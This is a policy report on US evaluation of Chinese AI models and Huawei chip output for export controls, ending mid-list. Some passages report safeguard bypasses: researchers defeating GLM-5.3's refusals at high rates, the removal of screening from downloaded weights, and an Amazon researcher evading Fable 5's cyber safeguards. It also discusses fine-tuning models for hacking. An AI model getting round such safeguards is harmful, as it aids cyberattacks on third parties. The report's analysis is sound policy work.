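In September 2025, CAISI said that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than American ones. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35 per cent less on average. But by May 2026, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than its American rival on five of seven benchmarks, costing between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more depending on the benchmark.

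In May, CAISI compared DeepSeek with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after its exclusions. CAISI said it had excluded models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token (the small chunks of text by which developers bill). This is a reasonable way to find the best-value American model, but it gives little idea of how DeepSeek compares with the models that most American developers promote. UK AISI compared DeepSeek V4 with Opus 4.5, which matched it on short hacking tasks, and estimated that DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus $12.50.

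CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the money spent on failed attempts. DeepSeek charges more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input but only a fifth as much for text the model has already processed, which favours DeepSeek on long jobs that repeatedly reread the same files. Prices may also not reflect the real cost of computing, since the House Homeland Security Committee found that leading Chinese developers receive subsidies.

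Price affects the capability gap between models. CAISI gives every model the same token allowance to make the comparison fair, but a criminal has a budget in dollars and could run DeepSeek V4 more than 40 times for the price of one run of Opus 4.5. If repeated attempts help, a test with equal token limits understates what that criminal could do with the cheaper model.

CAISI has also stopped reporting how often Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. It measured this in its first two evaluations but left it out of its reports on DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 without explaining why. CAISI had found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the problem. The White House's reported halt on publications can't fully account for the omission, because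 it came in June and CAISI had published the DeepSeek V4 report on 1 May. CAISI may have thought it had already proved the point, or wanted its few staff to concentrate on hacking. The lack of explanation makes it harder to trust that CAISI publishes what it finds, and a sentence in each report giving the reason would fix that.

### Testing before release

Since no Chinese developer gives CAISI early access, "early" testing of a Chinese model has to mean something else.

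Government teams can test a model after it appears online but before its weights are released. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI published their results on 23 July, four days before the deadline. They ran only a selection of hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. They based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models. Four days is very little time for a company to protect its network, but officials would at least know what to expect before the release.

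Z.ai gave outsiders slightly longer with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in the meantime, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

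The delay was useful, but the safety controls had an obvious weakness. Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and had trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect a model that runs on Z.ai's computers, but someone who downloads the weights can leave both out and then has only the trained refusals to overcome. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but anyone who has the weights can repeat the experiment.

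CAISI published its own assessment about three weeks after the weights were due. It could in principle have tested the online version in August, but that would have shown Z.ai the test questions. With GLM-5.2, it had avoided that risk by downloading the weights and never querying Z.ai's service. If another Chinese developer announces a delay, CAISI could use public tests such as ExploitBench during the wait and save PortBench for the downloaded copy.

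A better warning about GLM-5.3 was available in June. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further training. Much of this was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. The base model had therefore been public for two months when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and CAISI had finished testing GLM-5.2 five weeks before the announcement. In the corrected Japanese runs, the extra training raised the ExploitBench score from 21 per cent to 52.

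CAISI's July report was accurate about GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had released it. It didn't measure how much better the model could get at hacking with more training, which is what a team that wants early warning most needs to know. The team could find out by downloading the model, training it on hacking exercises for a few weeks, and measuring how fast it improves. CAISI hasn't gone nearly that far in its published work, and its July tests left even the models' trained refusals in place. The experiment would need expensive chips and people who know how to train models, and the team would have to guard the result because it would be a better hacking tool. Even a modest version might have shown in July that GLM-5.2 had a lot of room to improve. A forecast based on computing power would also have to allow for this kind of later training.

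### Which results bear on an export control

In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, scored 52 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 33 per cent. On that evidence, if BIS controlled exports of Opus 4.8 because of its hacking ability, the control would do little to prevent the kind of attack that ExploitBench measures.

A control on a stronger model, such as Mythos 5, would need a new comparison under equal conditions. Testing the Chinese model for that comparison need not be slow or expensive. The Japanese institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 through all 41 tasks cost about $679, and the runs took just over 74 hours of computing time.

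ExploitBench covers only part of what an export control would be meant to prevent. It uses known flaws, which a model may have read about in training, and it runs V8 without the other protections of a real browser. If the government is worried that a foreign power will find new flaws, it needs a test that contains undiscovered ones. Irregular's open-ended research exercise comes close to this, and GLM-5.2 solved nothing in it. A control could therefore be pointless against the exploitation of known flaws but still worthwhile against the discovery of new ones.

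The overall gap in months may help the president judge how the competition is going, but a licensing officer can't use it to tell whether another 10,000 chips would matter to a Chinese developer. It also doesn't show whether chip controls work, because without them an eight-month gap might have been three months or still eight.

A federal department choosing software cares whether outsiders can hijack a model or whether it repeats propaganda, but these questions matter little to BIS. CAISI measured how readily and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered biology questions but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the results can't show that the model would help anyone make a weapon.

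Even the relevant results go out of date quickly. CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, a month after the model's release, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks later. A BIS official relying on the July report in September would have thought the best open-weight model was well behind Opus 4.8 at writing attacks, when one that was better at it than Opus 4.8 was already free to download.

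## Estimating foreign chips and computing power before they reach the market

Tests of a Chinese model can be out of date within weeks, but chips change more slowly. A designer usually announces a new chip a year or more ahead, and the factory then needs months to make it, so analysts know about it well in advance. But they can't test the chip until it goes on sale. Before then, they have to take its speed from the designer's claims and estimate the quantity from what they know about the factories.

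### How the rules measure a chip

The formula for total processing performance appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the data sheet. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts.

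Performance density is that total divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic (the silicon that calculates, not the memory). Only logic with modern three-dimensional transistors counts. Without this second measure, a buyer could avoid a limit on large chips by linking several small ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security added it in October 2023 through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The original 2022 limit had depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data, and Nvidia had responded by selling China the H800, a chip with slower links.

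| What the limit decides | Total processing performance | Other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier of controlled chips | 4,800 or more | None |
| Upper tier | 1,600 or more | Density of 5.92 or more |
| Lower tier | 2,400 to 4,800 | Density from 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower tier | 1,600 or more | Density from 3.2 to 5.92 |
| Case-by-case review for sale to China | Under 21,000 | Memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second |
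| Renting to Chinese companies | Over 12,000,000 in one data centre or a linked group | Exporter knows of the use |

The first four rows exempt chips not designed or marketed for data centres, unless they reach 4,800. The China line comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS presumes it will refuse a licence for chips above that line. The data-centre limit dates from November 2026.

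The next table applies the formula to three chips, mostly using speeds that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The Ascend 950 is Huawei's main AI chip for 2026.

| Chip | Peak speed, in trillions of operations per second | Total processing performance | Approximate density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 19 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 at 4 bits | 13,500 × 4 = 54,000 | 32 |
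| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2,000 at 4 bits | 2,000 × 4 = 8,000 | 10 |

All three chips are well into the upper tier. The B300 is also far above the China line, while the H100 is below it. Huawei needs no American licence to sell its chip in China, but the calculation shows which American chips it could replace. Huawei's chip scores about half as high as the H100, which first shipped in 2022.

An analyst can easily get this calculation wrong because Nvidia also advertises an H100 speed that is twice as high but applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zero. The rule excludes that figure. Using it would give 31,664 and wrongly put the H100 above the China line.

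Chip designers can also do the calculation. Nvidia's H20, which it made for China, scores about 2,370 with a density of 2.9, just below the limits of 2,400 and 3.2.

A new foreign chip can also score lower than its predecessor. Epoch AI's totals imply that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, scores about 12,500, which is higher than the 950's score. TSMC in Taiwan reportedly made many of the 910C's dies (single pieces of silicon). The 950 depends much more on China's SMIC, which has more trouble making large dies, and Huawei cut the logic from two dies of about 665 square millimetres to two of about 400. An analyst who extrapolated from Huawei's past progress would have predicted a faster chip.

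### From wafers to finished chips

Estimating how many chips a company can make starts with wafers, the round slices of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of a die. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. If SMIC set aside 5,000 of those a month for the Ascend 950, that would be 60,000 wafers a year.

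A standard wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, so the factory would print about 8.6 million. Many won't work. If defects fall at random, the working share is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70 per cent of Huawei's phone dies work. Those measure 137 square millimetres, which implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that rate only 35 per cent of 400-millimetre dies would work, and 18 per cent of the 910C's larger ones. SMIC would therefore get about 3 million good dies.

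Each Ascend 950 needs two dies, so three million dies are enough for 1.5 million chips. Workers then have to join the dies and memory in one package, and some packages fail. If 80 per cent succeed, Huawei gets 1.2 million chips.

That answer depends heavily on the yield, which Huawei and SMIC don't publish. The same wafers give about 770,000 Ascends if 60 per cent of the phone dies work, and about 1.8 million if 80 per cent do. The formula may also underestimate the number of usable chips, because a designer can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

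The chip also needs memory, and most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the logic. Huawei can finish only as many chips as it has both logic and memory for. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, so most of the logic dies in the example would have to wait in storage or go into a chip with slower memory.

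Huawei had planned for this shortage by buying foreign memory. BIS announced a control on HBM on 2 December 2024 but didn't require full compliance until 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that month, and China built up about 13 million in all. Epoch AI used that figure to estimate how many more 910Cs Huawei could make from the stockpile in 2026:

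1. The 13 million stacks hold 16 gigabytes each, or 208 million in total. Epoch assumes Huawei got 80 per cent, about 166 million.
2. Huawei's late-2024 and 2025 production was roughly 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes and 610,000 910Cs with 128. Those contain about 97 million gigabytes.
3. If only 80 per cent of packages succeed, Huawei used up nearly 122 million gigabytes to make them, which leaves about 45 million.
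4. Allowing for the same failures, each further 910C needs 160 gigabytes. The remainder is enough for 280,000 chips.

Changing the two assumptions by ten percentage points moves the answer a long way.

| Share of packages that succeed | Huawei's share of the stockpile | 910Cs still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 36,000 |
| 70% | 80% | 150,000 |
| 80% | 80% | 280,000 |
| 90% | 80% | 410,000 |
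| 90% | 90% | 556,000 |

The range is wide because the result is a small difference between two large numbers. The team would learn more from one reliable report of what was left in Huawei's warehouse than from improving its calculations.

Other Chinese companies want the same supplies. Cambricon, a smaller chip designer, competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and hopes to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. An estimate of Huawei's chip output can therefore be wrong even if the estimate for all of China is right.

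Slow production gives analysts more warning. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become packaged Huawei Ascend chips, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. Analysts who learn in January how many wafers SMIC has started can estimate Huawei's supply for September.

### How many chips Huawei has made

In June 2025 Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Independent estimates have all been higher.

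| When | Who | Ascend chips in 2025 | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Kessler | At most 200,000 | No figure |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Under 1 million without more foreign memory |
| Autumn 2025 | Bloomberg's sources | About 300,000 of the 910C alone | About 600,000 of the 910C alone |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Kessler's ceiling now looks too low by a factor of about four. BIS does not appear to have published its calculation, so outsiders can't tell why. BIS may have counted only what SMIC could make and left out foreign parts. Patel and colleagues say Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls.

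The two estimates near 800,000 are not fully independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's data on memory. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports figures from Bloomberg's sources that imply less than half as many 910Cs in 2025 as Patel and colleagues' figures do. Even that lower number, for the 910C alone, exceeds Kessler's limit for all models combined. The same sources expected up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, which would make only 800,000 two-die chips, so an analyst has to check whether a figure refers to dies or chips.

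Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 was less accurate. They expected Huawei's output to fall as foreign memory ran out, but Epoch AI thinks it will nearly double, and *The Wall Street Journal* has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. Patel and colleagues forecast the supply of Chinese memory quite well, since Epoch attributes only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips to domestic HBM. Their error came mainly from the 950PR, a version of the Ascend 950 with slower, more plentiful memory. Huawei reportedly planned to make 750,000 of them. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei designed the 950PR for reading the user's prompt, the stage of running a model that depends least on fast memory.

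None of these estimates puts Huawei near Nvidia, which sold about 4.5 million much faster chips in 2025. An official using Kessler's number would have correctly concluded that China had not caught up. The same number would have been more misleading in a foreign-availability case, where the legal test is whether China can make enough chips for its military needs.

The Straits Times (2026), in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, gave 2027 as the expected release year for Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960. In September 2026, Huawei changed its plans again, bringing the training version forward by three quarters, and admitted that supply couldn't keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). The admission is more believable than the new date, because a company looking for customers has little reason to invent a shortage.

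### The surprise of 2023

The 7-nanometre processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro had already shown that officials could underestimate Chinese production. The phone went on sale in August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. The next month, she told a House committee that the United States had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale.

She was technically right, since one teardown couldn't prove mass production. But there had been a warning a year earlier, when TechInsights found that SMIC had made a bitcoin-mining chip with a 7-nanometre process. Mining chips are small and simple, so a chipmaker can practise on them before moving on to phone processors and then large AI chips. SMIC also didn't need the most advanced printing machines, which China couldn't buy. Patel and colleagues note that an older Dutch machine, which China could still import, can make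 7-nanometre chips.

Huawei is repeating this approach with a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area. According to Epoch AI, it is using the technique in a phone chip in 2026 and plans to bring it to the Ascend line in 2030. Stacking large dies will be much harder: at the defect rate in the earlier example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, compared with roughly 1 per cent of stacks built from 800-square-millimetre dies. American export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers. A team that tracked the phone chips' yields and the sales of those machines might be able to predict the 2030 Ascend chip several years ahead.

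### From chips to usable computing power

Analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same total rated speed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output of 1.5 million chips equals 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch's range.

Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese developers use chips that they import legally, smuggle or rent abroad. Legal imports are the easiest to count, because the January 2026 rule requires exporters to report their US sales and limits shipments of each product to China to half its US sales. But the limit is a poor guide to how many chips China will buy.

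The evidence on smuggling is much weaker. To estimate how much memory is smuggled, Epoch AI looked at two Samsung distributors that publish their monthly revenue and allegedly supply smugglers. It treated any revenue above the usual level as illegal sales and divided that revenue by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch calls the result highly speculative, and the method would also count an ordinary increase in business as smuggling.

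Rented chips are easy to miss or count twice, since a company in Beijing may be using chips located in Malaysia. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that investigators suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of selling this kind of remote access to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List on 23 November, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study of American technology controls by the research firm Rhodium Group.

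The new limit on renting, 12 million in total processing performance, equals about 760 H100s or 220 B300s. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported using to train V3 would total about 32 million, so a similar cluster would exceed the limit today. Data centres that already supplied more than the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster. By mid-February 2027, the applications should give BIS a much better idea of how much computing power Chinese companies rent.

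A chip's rated speed doesn't show how much useful work it can do. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's, though Epoch AI expects it to improve as Chinese developers use it more. Even on the same Nvidia system, SemiAnalysis found that one program produced nearly five times as much text per second as another.

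Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system links up to 8,192, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. On paper, 8,192 Ascend 950s equal about 4,100 H100s, but distant chips have to share connections and may wait for data. More switches and optical parts also mean more breakdowns. Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well the system works.

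Total processing performance can also understate Huawei's strength, because the speed at which a chip generates text often depends more on how fast it reads its memory than on how fast it calculates. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, its 2028 output would be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by calculating speed but 3.2 per cent by memory bandwidth. The team should report both measures, because calculating speed matters more for training and memory bandwidth matters more for serving millions of users.

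### Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group published its scenarios on 2 December 2026. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including capacity they rent abroad.

In the strict scenario, the US government enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws licences for Nvidia's H200. The American advantage in 2027 then rises from 6 times to 12 times. In the other scenario, President Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese firms rent computing power from large American cloud companies.

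| American advantage in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |
| Deal-making | 5 times | 3 times |

The American advantage depends as much on Chinese production as on American policy. Strict enforcement raises it from 5 times to 17 if Chinese production grows slowly, but only from 3 to 5 if production grows quickly. A fivefold advantage in 2030 could therefore result from strict enforcement and fast production growth or from looser enforcement and slow growth, and officials couldn't tell which from that number alone.

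These are scenarios, and Rhodium thinks something between the two policies is more likely than either. Epoch AI is fairly pessimistic about Chinese production. It roughly estimates that even if China's memory industry grows very fast, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Rhodium's and Epoch's figures measure different things, since Nvidia sells to the whole world and Rhodium includes foreign chips on the Chinese side. But both depend heavily on how fast Chinese factories improve, which the monitoring team could help estimate.

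### Predicting the next model

The computing power used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the length of the run. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of that speed, 30,000 H100s would take about 14 weeks to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in China's draft export rules. A developer would need about 59,000 Ascend 950s to do the same in that time, or twice as many if Huawei's software were half as efficient.

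A calculation like this can rule out some outcomes. For example, a developer with only 5,000 H100s won't finish such a run by spring. It may also help predict delays. Patel and colleagues say that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and they think V4 would have appeared sooner without export controls.

An estimate of a country's total computing power is a poor guide to how good a model will be, because it doesn't show how much one developer will get, or how that developer will divide its chips between training, experiments and serving paying customers. A large training run can also go badly.

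Better training methods are a bigger problem for the forecast, because they let a developer reach the same ability with less computing power. If they halve the amount needed every year, a country with a fifth of America's computing power could match today's American models in a little over two years without buying another chip. A country with a seventeenth would need about four years. American developers would have moved ahead by then, but an export control meant to keep a particular ability out of China would have failed.

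The actual delay could be even shorter. Rhodium estimates the current advantage in computing power at about six times, yet the tests found Chinese models only months behind. Copying American models may partly explain why the gap is so small. Further training can also improve a model quickly, as it did with GLM-5.3's hacking ability. The American Action Forum sees DeepSeek's success with limited chips as a sign that China can adapt. It compares the situation to Cold War export controls, which delayed Soviet-bloc technology but didn't stop it.

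Computing power might become a better predictor of AI capability if AI systems take over AI research. A country with more chips could then run more automated researchers and find better methods sooner. Anthropic and supporters of tight controls expect something like this within a limited period, according to Rhodium, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang regards it as another ordinary step in AI development. If Anthropic is right, an error of a few hundred thousand chips in an estimate of Chinese production would matter more than it does now.

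## Whether technical findings change export-control decisions

An accurate estimate of Chinese chip production affects export controls only if an official acts on it. Officials have five main ways to do so, which differ in speed and in how many departments have to agree.

| Route | Who decides | Typical speed | A finding that might prompt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the control list | BIS, after consulting Defense, Energy and State | Months or years | Foreign factories can make an equally fast chip |
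| Licence condition | BIS and the same three departments | Weeks | The buyer can't keep strangers off its network |
| Entity List addition | A committee of Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes Treasury | Months | A company's chips have reached a forbidden user |
| Letter to one company | BIS | Days | A new product is more capable than the rules anticipated |
| New rule | BIS formally, though others may write it | Months | Chinese developers are renting chips they can't buy |

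The Entity List committee adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Evidence that a listed company is harmless therefore leads to its removal only if every department on the committee accepts it.

### The computer-speed limits of the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of powerful computers by their speed, measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, they kept crossing the limit. The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study from Stanford University, which Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart published in 1995 as *Building on the Basics*.

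The three researchers argued that a speed limit is justified only if some important military problems need that much computing, hostile countries are able to work on those problems, and governments can keep the machines away from them. A sensible limit therefore had to lie between a lower bound, the speed of the best computers that a determined foreign buyer could get anyway, and an upper bound, the speed that the military problems required. If the lower bound rose above the upper bound, no limit was justified.

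To find the lower bound, the researchers asked which computers foreign countries could obtain, regardless of who made them. A computer was hard to control if it was small and cheap, if dealers sold thousands of them, or if the buyer could add processors later. The researchers concluded that American technology of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS was already beyond control, and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. Their test was looser than the legal test for foreign availability, which requires a source outside US jurisdiction.

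President Clinton announced new limits in October 1995, and they took effect in January. For a group of countries that included China and Russia, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers and above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian ones. The civilian limit matched the researchers' forecast for 1997.

The arrangement soon caused problems because exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. In 1996, Silicon Graphics sold four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Congress responded in late 1997 by requiring companies to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries.

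In September 1998, the congressional auditors at GAO criticised the study for giving too little evidence that governments couldn't control such computers. They also criticised it for not assessing how countries of concern would use the computers for military purposes, although the government had asked for this. The study's principal author replied that the government's own data were too poor. The administration had raised the limits without analysing these military uses itself.

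The first criticism is more damaging, since the 7,000 figure depended on that claim. But the researchers were right about the direction. Computers improved so quickly that by 1999 export rules treated an Apple desktop as a supercomputer, and Apple advertised this with pictures of tanks. By 2002 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS. A technical team with access to intelligence could have filled the second gap. It might have discovered, for example, that Russian weapons designers were short of computing power and that a few mid-range American machines would help them a great deal.

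### A teardown that led to three controls

The discovery in October 2024 of TSMC silicon inside a Huawei AI processor is the best recent example of a technical finding that changed policy. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the part. Reuters reported in November that Commerce had sent TSMC a letter restricting production of advanced AI chips for Chinese customers.

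In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) put Sophgo companies in China and Singapore on the Entity List, partly because they posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". Sophgo had denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS also told chip factories to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled AI processor unless an approved designer had ordered it or a trusted company had confirmed that it was too small to be one.

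One teardown contributed to a letter, a rule and an Entity List addition in about three months. The evidence was physical, it pointed to a particular supplier, and that supplier cooperated. But the evidence came very late, after TSMC had made millions of the dies.

### The H20 restriction and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under the limits that the Bureau of Industry and Security had set in October 2023. The limits are based on how fast a chip calculates, and the H100 calculates nearly seven times as fast as the H20. But the H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip reads memory, so judging the H20 by calculating speed alone greatly understates its usefulness for running a finished model.

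Anyone could have learned this from Nvidia's data sheet. Outside analysts had been complaining about the H20 for more than a year when the government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia told investors that officials were worried the chip might end up in Chinese supercomputers, and took a $4.5 billion charge.

Three months later the administration changed its mind. Lutnick told Reuters that the chips had become part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed from China. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales.

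The H20 was the same chip in July as in April, but officials defended the reversal on technical grounds. Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and Trump called it obsolete. Twenty security specialists and former officials wrote to Lutnick in July that it was better than the H100 at running models. Both sides had a point, because the chip was slow at calculating but fast at reading memory, and each side chose the measure that supported its case. A technical team could have explained the difference in a page, but it couldn't have told the president whether getting magnets was worth selling the chip.

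Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia sold very few.

### Opening the market to the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. This time an estimate of foreign capability seems to have influenced the decision. Bloomberg reported, citing an unnamed person, that White House officials had concluded that Huawei's largest system performed about as well as Nvidia's, and that Huawei could make a few million of its 910C chips in 2026.

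Six months earlier, Kessler had given Congress a ceiling of 200,000 chips for 2025, which now looks far too low. The White House figure looks too high, since Epoch AI later put Huawei's whole output for 2026 at 1.5 million chips, including many of other types. If Bloomberg's account is right, the government replaced one bad estimate with another and based a major decision on the second. This is a good argument for a technical team, provided that it shows its working, because someone could then have asked why the estimate had risen at least tenfold in half a year.

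With a better estimate, officials might still have approved the sale, but they would also have known that selling about 880,000 H200s could double the supply. The H200 has the same calculating speed as the H100, so this number of them would provide as much computing power as all the chips Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into a rule that replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Although the rule loosened the regulations, it includes a limit on memory bandwidth, so they did eventually reflect the point about the H20.

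The conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security rule give technical staff regular work. The chips must already be on sale in the United States. The exporter has to show that Chinese orders won't take factory capacity from American customers and that the buyer has adequate security procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips' performance.

The laboratory test provides limited information. It can reveal that a chip is faster than its exporter admits, but Nvidia has little reason to lie about a product it sells openly, and no test of the chip can show what the buyer will do with it. The testing requirement also helps the government collect its share, because it brings chips made in Taiwan into the United States, where the administration had just imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such shipments.

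On the day of Trump's announcement, prosecutors in Texas said they had broken up a network that smuggled H100 and H200 chips to China. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reported the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. The two announcements were awkward together but not contradictory, because a licence lets officials vet the buyer and count the chips, while smuggling prevents both.

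### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, three days after the company launched the two models. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* traces the decision to an Amazon researcher who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models, but it also develops its own.

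The safeguard was meant to stop people from using Fable to find software flaws for cyberattacks. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), Anthropic replied that the bypass had uncovered only "minor" flaws, which other public models could also find. The company argued for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

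Anthropic's reply amounted to a claim that other public models could find the same flaws. Testers could have checked this in a few days by giving the same code to those models, including the best Chinese ones, and counting the flaws each one found. If a free Chinese model had found them all, this particular bypass would have been a poor reason to cut off foreigners. If none of the models had, Anthropic's defence would have failed. Commerce does not appear to have published any such comparison.

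The order was also an odd match for the evidence. An American criminal who knew the bypass could have used it as easily as a foreign one, yet the letter restricted only foreign persons. Commerce may have used an export control because it had no other power to stop the release quickly. The wider concern about foreign intelligence services fits an export control better, but it didn't require a worldwide one.

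S&P Global reported Kessler's testimony that the decision had no interagency review, so the Defense and Energy Departments had no formal opportunity to examine the evidence. On 18 June, Rep. Liccardo asked Commerce what the action meant for other developers. His office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) described the action as a significant new use of export-control powers. The office had to rely on public accounts and conversations with experts to work out which legal authority Commerce had used.

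Technical work seems to have mattered more to how the order ended. In the 26 June letter, Commerce told Anthropic that it had evaluated the models' "diversion risks" and that Lutnick was satisfied with the safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on standards and future releases. At first, only the organizations named in an annex could use Mythos 5.

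The remaining restrictions ended four days later, after several weeks of discussions about preventing misuse, according to MeriTalk. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the change to additional safeguards. This is a reasonable way for a technical dispute to end, but without the test results, outsiders can't tell how much safer the models had become or whether officials had simply decided the first order was too broad.

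### The Megaspeed inquiry

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers. The official chronology comes from a joint statement with Commerce that the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November:

- In 2024, Commerce's monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity, and the department opened an investigation.
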